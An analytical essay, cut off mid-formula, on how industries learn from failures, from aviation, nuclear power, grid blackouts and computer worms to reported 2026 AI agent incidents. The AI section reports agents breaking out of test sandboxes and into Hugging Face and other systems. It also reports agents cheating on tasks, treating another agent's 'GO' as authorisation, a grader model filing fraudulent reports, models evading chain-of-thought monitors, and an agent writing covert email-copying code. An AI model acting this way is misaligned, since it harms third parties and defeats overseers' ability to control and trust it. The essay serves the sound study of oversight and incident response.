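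Flying became much safer. American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86 (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002, *Learning from Complexity*). But the rate had already fallen to 9.1 by 1971–75, so confidential reporting can't explain most of the improvement. Better aircraft and navigation probably helped too.

### The 132 days between two crashes

These institutions did not prevent a second disaster with the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The plane had a program called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was giving false readings. The program activated more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

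The response went as follows, counting from the day of the crash:

- Day 8: Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. An emergency FAA directive also pointed pilots to existing procedures, but didn't mention MCAS.
- Day 29: Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) described as containing no analysis.
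- Day 132: an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in strikingly similar circumstances, killing 157 people.
- Day 135: the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.
- Day 165: Boeing had aimed to finish redesigning the software by this date.
- Day 751: the FAA approved the redesigned plane to fly again.

Boeing's planned fix would have come 33 days too late to prevent the second crash. Grounding the planes would have prevented it, and regulators could have done that from the start without anyone understanding MCAS. But after a single crash, they couldn't be sure the design was at fault, and grounding a fleet is expensive, so they relied on warning pilots instead.

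FAA certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Lion Air crash, and some had never seen a full account of how it worked, the transport department's inspector general found (Insurance Journal, 2020). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed design flaws, false assumptions about how pilots would react, and poor oversight in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which would mean that a plane could pass every required test and still be unsafe.

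The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues that the review identified during the long grounding, and the new design used two flight control computers at once. Taking longer to learn from a failure can therefore produce a better fix, provided people stop using the system in the meantime.

### Three Mile Island and the plant that had the fault before

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They concluded from another instrument that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

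In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to send clearer instructions to every plant with its reactors. The company hadn't sent them by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

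President Carter appointed a commission, which published its explanation seven months after the accident. Two months later, in December 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share lessons and raise standards. INPO collects reports of faults, warns other plants about them, and sends teams to inspect and grade each plant. All the companies that run US nuclear plants belong to it.

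INPO is good evidence that an industry can build a learning institution quickly, but its members had unusual reasons to cooperate. Another accident at any nuclear plant could have turned the public against all of them. Their insurer also considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, and a government regulator can close an unsafe plant. A company whose pricing agents quietly overcharge customers has no similar reason to worry about its rivals' agents.

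No US commercial reactor has had a core melt since Three Mile Island, but operators still missed some dangers. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years, even though both INPO and the regulator inspected the plant.

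### Voluntary rules for a shared grid

Large blackouts are the closest of these precedents to interaction failures, because a device that protects one line can overload the next. On 9 November 1965, a relay at a power station in Ontario disconnected a line because it was carrying more current than the relay's setting allowed. The relay worked as engineers had set it, but demand had grown since they chose the setting. The power moved to four other lines, and when they disconnected too, it surged into New York State. Within minutes, about 30 million people in the US and Canada had no electricity.

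The same thing happens in a simplified grid with five lines, each with a limit of 120 units. If each line carries 90 and one trips, the other four carry 112.5 each and the failure stays local. If demand rises by a ninth, each line carries 100, and losing one puts 125 on each of the others, so they all trip. The grid and its safeguards are the same in both cases, and testing a single relay would not reveal the problem.

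US government investigators explained the blackout in about four weeks. In 1968 the power companies set up a council to write reliability standards, but following them was voluntary.

On 14 August 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio failed after sagging into trees that the power company FirstEnergy hadn't cut back. A software fault had silenced the alarms in its control room, so the operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. For about an hour, they could probably have contained the failure by cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron. It then spread across the region in minutes and left about 50 million people without power.

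A joint US–Canadian task force published its first findings three months later. It found that companies had broken the voluntary standards and that overgrown trees had also contributed to earlier blackouts. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and they became mandatory in June 2007, more than 41 years after the 1965 blackout.

North America had no blackout on the scale of 2003 in the next two decades, but that is weak evidence that the new rules worked. Nearly 38 years passed between the 1965 and 2003 blackouts. If such blackouts happen at random once every 38 years on average, the chance of going 20 years without one is e^(−20/38), or about 59%, even if the new rules had no effect.

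### Worms that outran their repair

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one that spread across the internet. A common but rough estimate is that it infected about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and circulated fixes within days. Later that month, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the first computer emergency response team, known as CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such incidents.

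CERT made it easier for people to warn each other, but later worms left less time for warnings. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines, and the number infected doubled about every 37 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that infections by the Slammer worm, which struck on 25 January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

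Code Red had to wait for a reply from each machine it tried to infect. Slammer fitted into a single small packet of data and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes how this traffic overloaded networks, although the worm contained no instructions to do damage. Some cash machines stopped working, airlines cancelled flights, and an emergency call centre in Washington state lost the use of its data-entry terminals.

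The Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software that a researcher had found six months earlier. Microsoft had published a patch before the flaw became public, but the owners of at least 75,000 machines hadn't installed it. Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This reduced congestion, but the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect. Blocking was unusually easy because little else used the same port. If Slammer had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm did.

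If more owners had installed the repair, they would have protected their own machines but barely delayed the worm's spread to others. Suppose half the owners of the 75,000 infected machines had installed it. Each copy of the worm would then have found a victim half as often, so the number of infected machines would have doubled every 17 seconds. If it had kept up that speed, the worm would have spread from a single machine to the remaining 37,500 in about four and a half minutes.

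In the random-network model of agents, each agent had only a few links, so a fix could contain a fault without reaching everyone. The Slammer worm could try any address on the internet, so nearly everyone needed the fix. Agents that can contact any other agent they find online would be more like Slammer than like agents with a few regular suppliers.

Programmers had also repaired individual faults without eliminating the underlying weakness. One of the Morris worm's methods was a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has space for and the excess overwrites other parts of its memory. Slammer used another buffer overflow more than 14 years later.

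### How long each step took

Every interval in the table except the last starts at the failure. For the institutions and reporting systems, the date in force is the date they started, so their effects took longer than the interval shown to reach every company.

| Failure | Time until an explanation | Main response | Time until it was in force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWA crash, 1974 | About a year | Confidential reporting of near misses | About 16 months | Accident rates kept falling |
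| Lion Air crash, 2018 | A year for the final report | Redesigned 737 MAX | 25 months | Second crash after 132 days |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 7 months | INPO | 9 months | No further US core melt |
| Blackout, 1965 | 4 weeks | Council with voluntary standards | 31 months | Larger blackout in 2003 |
| Blackout, 2003 | 3 months | Mandatory standards | 46 months | No blackout as large for two decades |
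| Morris worm, 1988 | Days | CERT | Weeks | Larger and faster worms |
| Slammer, 2003 | Flaw known 6 months before | Software repair | Available 6 months before | Over 90% of vulnerable machines infected |

Explanations usually came well before effective fixes. Investigators explained the 1965 blackout in four weeks, but the industry went without mandatory standards for four decades. Better tools for tracing failures between AI agents would therefore help less if nobody could make companies act on the results.

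If exposure doubles every 21 months, as the share of US firms using AI does, it would grow by about a third in the nine months it took to found INPO and more than double in the 25 months it took to fix the 737 MAX. If exposure doubles every four months, it would grow nearly fivefold in nine months and 76-fold in 25. An institution that starts work after nine months could keep up with the slower growth but would struggle with the faster growth.

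### When companies learn from failure

Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether airlines learn more from failures with many kinds of cause or from failures with few. They collected 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997, and two people sorted the causes into 23 categories. If p is the share of causes in each category, their measure of variety was

−Σ p ln p

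An accident with one cause scores 0, and an accident with four different kinds of cause scores 1.39. Haunschild and Sullivan averaged these scores over each airline's previous three years, giving recent years more weight. They then checked whether the score predicted the next year's accidents and incidents, allowing for the airline's size, age, profits and number of past failures.

Airlines whose failures had more varied causes went on to have fewer failures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety score came with about 0.9 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average rate of 4.1. Variety across different accidents had a somewhat larger effect. Airlines with few types of aircraft benefited most, while those with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from other airlines and from general improvements.

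One explanation is that an airline can easily blame an accident on a single pilot, but investigates further when there is a mixture of causes. An airline executive told the researchers about two accidents at his company within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice, and in the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines. The airline had to investigate both accidents to find the connection between them, which was that its staff felt pressure to leave on time.

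*Failing to Learn* (2010), by Madsen and Desai, compared learning from failure with learning from success in the space industry. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had had failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai used a statistical model to estimate that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

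These organisations learned little from small failures. In 2002, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little, according to *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010). A few months later, foam broke off Columbia and the shuttle was destroyed, killing its seven crew members. The investigation that followed recommended 29 changes.

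Organisations tend to treat mistakes that do little damage as successes, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will learn from early mistakes of this kind. The evidence from airlines is more encouraging. Haunschild and Sullivan found that improvement followed varied incidents, not just accidents. Airlines may differ partly because aviation has long collected reports of near misses, though neither study tested this.

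The statistics behind both studies are also open to question. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* simulated data in which failures were random and nobody learned, then analysed it with a common method that counts an organisation's past successes and failures. The method usually showed strong signs of learning. Successes accumulate between failures, so each failure comes when the count of successes since the last one is at its highest. In the analysis, this pattern can look like evidence that past successes make failure more likely and past failures make it less likely.

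The critique lists both studies among those that used similar methods, but it weakens Madsen and Desai's more because they counted all past launches. Haunschild and Sullivan used a moving three-year window, similar to the remedy the critique recommends, and their main finding concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of failures. The recommended method showed little sign of learning in data on more than 111,000 US liver transplants. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same hospital was, if anything, more likely to die as well. The critique claims that the usual evidence exaggerates how reliably organisations learn from failure, not that they never do.

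### Four conditions for learning

The fields that improved had failures frequent enough to study and small enough to survive. The nine largest US airlines each averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996, and very few of these were disasters. Major blackouts, by contrast, came decades apart. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) notes that aviation has less to learn from as accidents become rarer, and recommends studying normal flights too. AI agents probably produce many small failures, but few become public.

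Investigators could also trace the causes of these earlier failures. A stuck valve, a sagging line and a worm's code left physical or digital evidence, and even a mistaken clearance left a recording of what the controller said. The logs of the server deal would contain no such evidence of the cause unless the companies had begun recording their agents' interpretations before the failure.

Competitors learned from each other's failures through a shared investigator or reporting system. United's near miss and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse were useful warnings, but they didn't reach the people who needed them. Aviation and nuclear power now have organizations whose job is to pass such warnings on. Somebody also has to make companies act on the warnings, as the long history of voluntary grid standards suggests. For AI agents, only marketplaces are well placed both to pass on warnings and to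 make companies act on them.

The technology also changed slowly enough for old lessons to remain useful. Regulators first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX was a version of the same aircraft half a century later. Most US reactors use designs from the 1960s and 1970s. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a finding about how two models misunderstand each other may soon be out of date. A cooling-off period or a definition of "delivery" would stay useful longer, because neither depends on which model an agent uses.

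Slow adoption helps most with the first of these conditions, since it keeps early failures small and leaves time for several to happen. It does much less to make causes traceable or to create an investigator. It also doesn't slow the replacement of models, which depends more on competition between developers than on how many customers they have.

### Fields that learned are easier to remember

These four fields are well known partly because they produced public investigations and lasting institutions, so they aren't a random sample of technologies. If nobody could trace the harm in a field, there would be no official report to include in the table. Social media is close to being such a field. Madsen and Desai chose space launches because failures there are obvious, so their results may not apply to price collusion or other failures that look like success.

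Analysts who study only technologies still in use will tend to find that early disasters led to improvement, because they miss the ones that people abandoned. The Hindenburg fire of 1937, for example, effectively ended passenger travel by airship, so airships never had the decades of falling accident rates that aeroplanes had.

The same bias can arise inside an industry. According to the University of Colorado Denver, Desai cites the lower accident rates of older airlines as a sign that they have learned from failure. But dangerous airlines may be more likely to close before they become old. Suppose half of an industry's airlines have two accidents a year and the other half have one. If the more dangerous half close, the average falls from 1.5 to 1 even if no airline has learned anything.

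This kind of improvement still makes passengers safer, and something similar could happen with agents if customers abandon unreliable ones. But customers would have to know which agent caused the harm. When a failure arises between two agents that each work well with other partners, customers may abandon the wrong one, or neither.

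## How quickly the agent incidents of 2026 were noticed, explained and answered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Records of the intrusion show how long most of the learning loop took. Nearly ten weeks passed between the first warning sign and the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI then took a day to connect its agents with the break-in and another five weeks to publish an explanation.

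### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI had not given most of these agents internet access or a way to contact each other, but the agents found ways to get both. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The date of the June alarm comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the date the intrusion ended comes from the blogger Dubach.

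- 12 May: During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. The service gradually becomes a message board.
- Late May: Agents reach the internet. A team at OpenAI notices this and some of the messages.
- 27 June: A security monitor raises an alarm. Staff on call trace it to the message board but decide that the test can continue.
- 4 July: The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also wipes the message board, and resumes testing.
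- 8 July: The agents are back on the internet and have a new message board.
- 11 July: They enter the systems that run Hugging Face's service.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cuts them off.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack.
- 19 July: Another alarm leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests. Agents also gain control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, and says so publicly the next day.
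- 26 August: OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem at least three times before the break-in. Suspicious behavior looked normal because the test asked agents to find and exploit security flaws. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that the company mistook the June alarm for part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

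The leaders who handled the July outage also didn't know how significant the message board was, although another team at the company had seen it in use in May. They repaired the service, and the agents were communicating again almost as soon as testing resumed. Stopping the tests on 27 June would have prevented the break-in two weeks later, even if nobody yet understood what the agents were doing.

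Hugging Face ended the intrusion about two days after the agents entered its main systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had the records that could identify them, but did not link the attack to its own models until four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

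The explanations were published 106 days after the first note. In that time, exposure would grow by about 12% if it doubles every 21 months, or by about 83% if it doubles every four months. The learning process was still incomplete at that point, because other developers had yet to apply the lessons.

### Agents that gave each other permission

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' conduct for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Summarizing their report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. According to California's complaint, about 700 of them took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face.

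The agents were looking for help with a test that was too hard for them. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their answers, because they believed it also checked how they had found them. OpenAI says its version of the program made no such check, so this work gained the agents nothing.

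Part of the problem was an interaction failure. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because those systems were outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although neither had the authority to approve anything. Other agents refused to take part, and one blocked a proposal to email the owner of a dataset.

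Testing each agent alone could have revealed that it would cheat when a task was too hard, but not that one agent would accept permission from another, or how much the agents could achieve by sharing discoveries. All the agents came from one developer, OpenAI, which could read every agent's messages and reasoning. This made the failure unusually easy to reconstruct.

The explanation is still incomplete. OpenAI believes the agents began contacting each other because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, since it would trace the behavior to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause.

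### Months before anyone outside knew

Other incidents took longer to discover. In the table, "by disclosure" means that the developer knew about the incident by the time it told someone outside the organization.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When outsiders learned of it | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Training pause and closer monitoring |
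| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By disclosure | 10 September, when the government was told | General tightening of tests |
| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | Mid-October | General tightening of tests |
| Break-ins during security tests (Anthropic) | From April | By disclosure | July to September | Pause in some tests and training |
| Posts on a German wiki (OpenAI) | Before September | Weeks before disclosure | 4 September, from outside researchers | Reporting framework on 16 September |
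| Escape during training (OpenAI) | 20 September | By disclosure | 25 September | Second pause |

Australia's government took 84 days to learn of the incident at the portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Until then, the people responsible for the portal could not look for damage or warn other agencies. The business magazine Inc. Russia lists incidents at Australian government sites among those in California's complaint against OpenAI.

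OpenAI now keeps a public page of such incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The four added that week had all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In one of the four, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

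These late discoveries show that OpenAI's monitoring missed a lot in June. They also suggest that the July break-in prompted a better search, since OpenAI went back through old records with improved tools. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after OpenAI did. OpenAI's public failure may have led them to check their own records, much as a shared reporting system is meant to do.

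Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four Anthropic incidents in which models meant to be working in closed tests had internet access by mistake. One model reached a real business with a name like its fictional target's and deleted records there. Another published harmful software that real systems installed. A third got into unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth read a stranger's personal information. Google also took months to disclose problems in its own tests.

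Outsiders found the wiki incident because the agents had left their messages in public. A dormant German site for software developers had received about 20 edits in ten years before it received roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The problem was obvious on the site, but hardly anyone visited it. OpenAI confirmed its role the next day. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

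The public record is also far from complete. California says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had disclosed only 27 of these cases. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the state's claims. If the figures are right, other companies could have learned from only about a third of the cases.

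Incident counts therefore depend on who compiles them. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reported cases, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above its March peak of 10.5. News of the Hugging Face break-in probably led people to report more, so this small rise is weak evidence of how often agents fail. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much shorter list that relies mostly on companies' own publications. METR warns that there may be far more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

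### Harm before adoption

Slow adoption didn't protect Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was for OpenAI's internal research and had no customers. Similarly, if a hospital waits three years before using agents, someone else's agent can still get into its systems. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) that using a model only internally doesn't make it safe.

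Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that society survived this failure and learned from it. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to the complaint, but the company kept running. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in a personal essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, but added that it might be the last such warning. If later agents hide their activity better, developers could miss the next small failure.

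### Pauses, alarms and a shelved model

OpenAI locked away the model most responsible and paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside security tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses gave staff time to make repairs and required no agreement between companies.

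OpenAI's main technical change is wider monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI already monitored many training runs this way, but not the tests that led to the break-in. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or tests. Researchers and security engineers respond to any serious alarm. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

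The 30-minute rule corrects the mistake of 27 June, when staff let the test continue. It makes stopping the default, so nobody needs to find the cause before stopping, and it shortens the time people take to react to an incident. OpenAI eventually wants severe alarms to shut agents down automatically, which would be a circuit breaker.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. If so, 30 minutes would have been quick enough. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so it knew where to look, like the researchers who found warning signs in trading data from before the Flash Crash. The estimate therefore doesn't show how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar incident.

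OpenAI is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. A model trained this way should ignore a "GO" from such an agent, but it would still have to recognise legitimate instructions from unfamiliar agents. That may be much harder when those agents belong to another company.

In November OpenAI also announced a trial in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, can examine its models, training data and monitoring systems. The trial could give AI something like aviation's independent investigators, but with much weaker powers. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

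### New incidents after the repairs

On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it had built more controls to keep risky work off the internet. An agent still escaped during training on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the affected run, and five days later it announced a much broader pause in training and testing its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

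The escape shows that OpenAI had not yet learned how to contain its agents, though the company had apparently become better at noticing when containment failed. The public learned of the September escape after five days, whereas the June payment from the cryptocurrency wallet took about 16 weeks to come to light. On 6 October an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports, and OpenAI disclosed this within ten days.

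However, this comparison makes detection in recent months look faster than it was. Suppose OpenAI finds half of all incidents within a week and the other half after four months. In mid-October, its list of September incidents would contain only the half it found within a week. It wouldn't find the other half until January. For the same reason, a short list of autumn incidents doesn't prove that failures have become rarer.

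In its complaint, California questions how seriously OpenAI took the second pause, saying that it lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. The necessary repairs may take only a few days, but outsiders would need to know what OpenAI changed to judge whether the pause was long enough. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its demands for documents mostly with information that was already public.

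Repairs can also cause new problems. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions. If so, a fix for one failure helped produce another, as when one stock-market safeguard set off the next in August 2015.

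The new monitoring, designed after July, could also lose some of its value within months as models change. The blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that OpenAI did release. The model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions, but in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought.

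Using more AI models as monitors doesn't remove this problem. Johnson cites testimony to Congress from METR and similar groups that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. But the October incident involved a model that was supposed to check others. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and did not consistently flag its behavior.

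Some people inside the companies share the concern that safeguards are falling behind. In late November, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over whether to release new models or even train them. Portfolio's summary of the article notes that it contains no comparable measurements over time. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the tools for controlling agents are improving more slowly than the agents. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to strengthen safety first.

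### How quickly other companies could react

Most companies that use agents have fewer security staff than OpenAI or Hugging Face. In a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, 32% of firms said they could contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% said they would need hours. The agents took an average of about 90 actions an hour against Hugging Face over the eight days that California's complaint covers. At that rate, a firm that needed four hours to stop a group of agents would face more than 350 actions, some of which might set off further actions by other agents.

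Even these answers may be optimistic, because the survey asked firms what they think they could do. OpenAI had a monitor, staff on call and an alarm two weeks before the break-in, and probably would have expected to respond faster than it did. An unannounced exercise in which someone planted a misbehaving agent and timed the response would be a better measure.

Firms have become more cautious about unsupervised agents. In surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, the share that allowed agents to change live systems without human review, or planned to, fell from 75% to 56%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people hold back when they see agents fail. But 56% is still a majority, and the figures alone can't show whether the summer's incidents caused the fall. Some of the fall could also be due to different kinds of firm answering each survey.

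Banks have also reacted. Hindustan Times cites reports that several US banks are restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop one that exceeds its authority. In June, before the break-in, India's central bank published draft guidance that would require banks to be able to suspend or switch off an AI model. Both measures would help a bank control its own agents, but a bank can't switch off a customer's agent.

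### What companies must report

Laws now require developers of the most capable models to report some failures to the authorities. The EU's reporting deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with its AI Act.

| Place and law | Start | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
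| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |

These deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident or concludes that one has occurred. They would not have covered the more than two months that passed before OpenAI discovered the payment from the cryptocurrency wallet. The laws can shorten the time between noticing a failure and telling a regulator, but in the 2026 incidents much of the delay came before anyone noticed.

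The laws also leave out many failures that would be useful to learn from. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. Catastrophic harm also counts, and so does a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it may not have qualified. California is suing OpenAI under state public nuisance and unfair competition laws instead. The Next Web points out that the wiki incident is also hard to classify under the EU code, because it was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm.

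OpenAI's own policy is broader in some ways. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, and was published with six reports. Such reports can cover near misses, and reporting those has been very useful in aviation. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can decide what to publish and when.

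None of the three laws has a category for a failure spread over two developers' agents. Each developer must report incidents that involve its own models. If two companies' agents together caused a death, both might have to file a report, but the laws don't require them to combine their records. The late delivery of the forty servers would not trigger a report, because nobody died, no one broke into anything, and each developer could truthfully say that its agent had worked as intended.

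### Almost no failures between developers

In most of the 2026 incidents, including Anthropic's, one developer's agents acted on systems that people run. The agents on OpenAI's message board did affect each other, but OpenAI had built them all. The escape of 20 September came slightly closer to an interaction between different developers' systems because, according to Press Trust of India, OpenAI's agent asked an outside chatbot a question. The failure in that case was still the agent's escape rather than anything the two systems did to each other.

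How these incidents were discovered helps explain the gap. Developers found many of them by searching records of their own tests, which usually don't include competitors' agents. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because they were somewhere they weren't allowed to be. Neither method would detect two agents misunderstanding each other while doing permitted work.

Tracing such a failure would also require more than one company to investigate. Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of finding their own part of it within three months. If their searches are independent, the chance that both succeed is 25%, and even then they must realise they have found the same incident. After the break-in, OpenAI could connect its agents with the damage without another developer's help because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

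## Whether lessons from few agents carry over to many

Lessons from early failures help only if later failures are similar. If a failure appears only once most sellers in a market use agents, nobody can learn from it before then. The clearest real case is pricing software at German petrol stations, which did no measurable harm in small local markets until every competing station had adopted it.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

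Pricing software that learns from its own results became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations didn't announce that they were using it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used prices to infer which stations were. They had the data because German stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same title:

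1. For each station, the researchers looked for sudden shifts in four habits: how often it changed prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather.
2. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these habits shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.
3. A well-run station might adopt early and also earn more for other reasons. To allow for this, they predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may have helped to pay for the software.
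4. They compared local markets according to how many stations had adopted.

Adoption raised profit margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. For markets with two stations, the estimate rose from 28% in a 2020 version by Assad to 38% in a 2021 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues.

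The working paper also found that margins didn't start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted. Where two competing stations both used the software, each became more likely to respond to a price cut immediately with one of its own, so a station gained little by undercutting the other. Neither became quicker to follow a price rise. The data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017.

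The researchers inferred both adoption and its effects, and they had no direct evidence that any company broke the law. They also couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same software. If the stations did, one supplier could have tested the combination in advance.

### What a trial would have missed

A station owner who tried the pricing software while the station across the road still set prices by hand would have found no change in the local market's margins. A regulator could have studied hundreds of such trials and also found no change.

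Suppose each station adopts the software independently with probability a. Both stations in a two-station market then use it with probability

a^2

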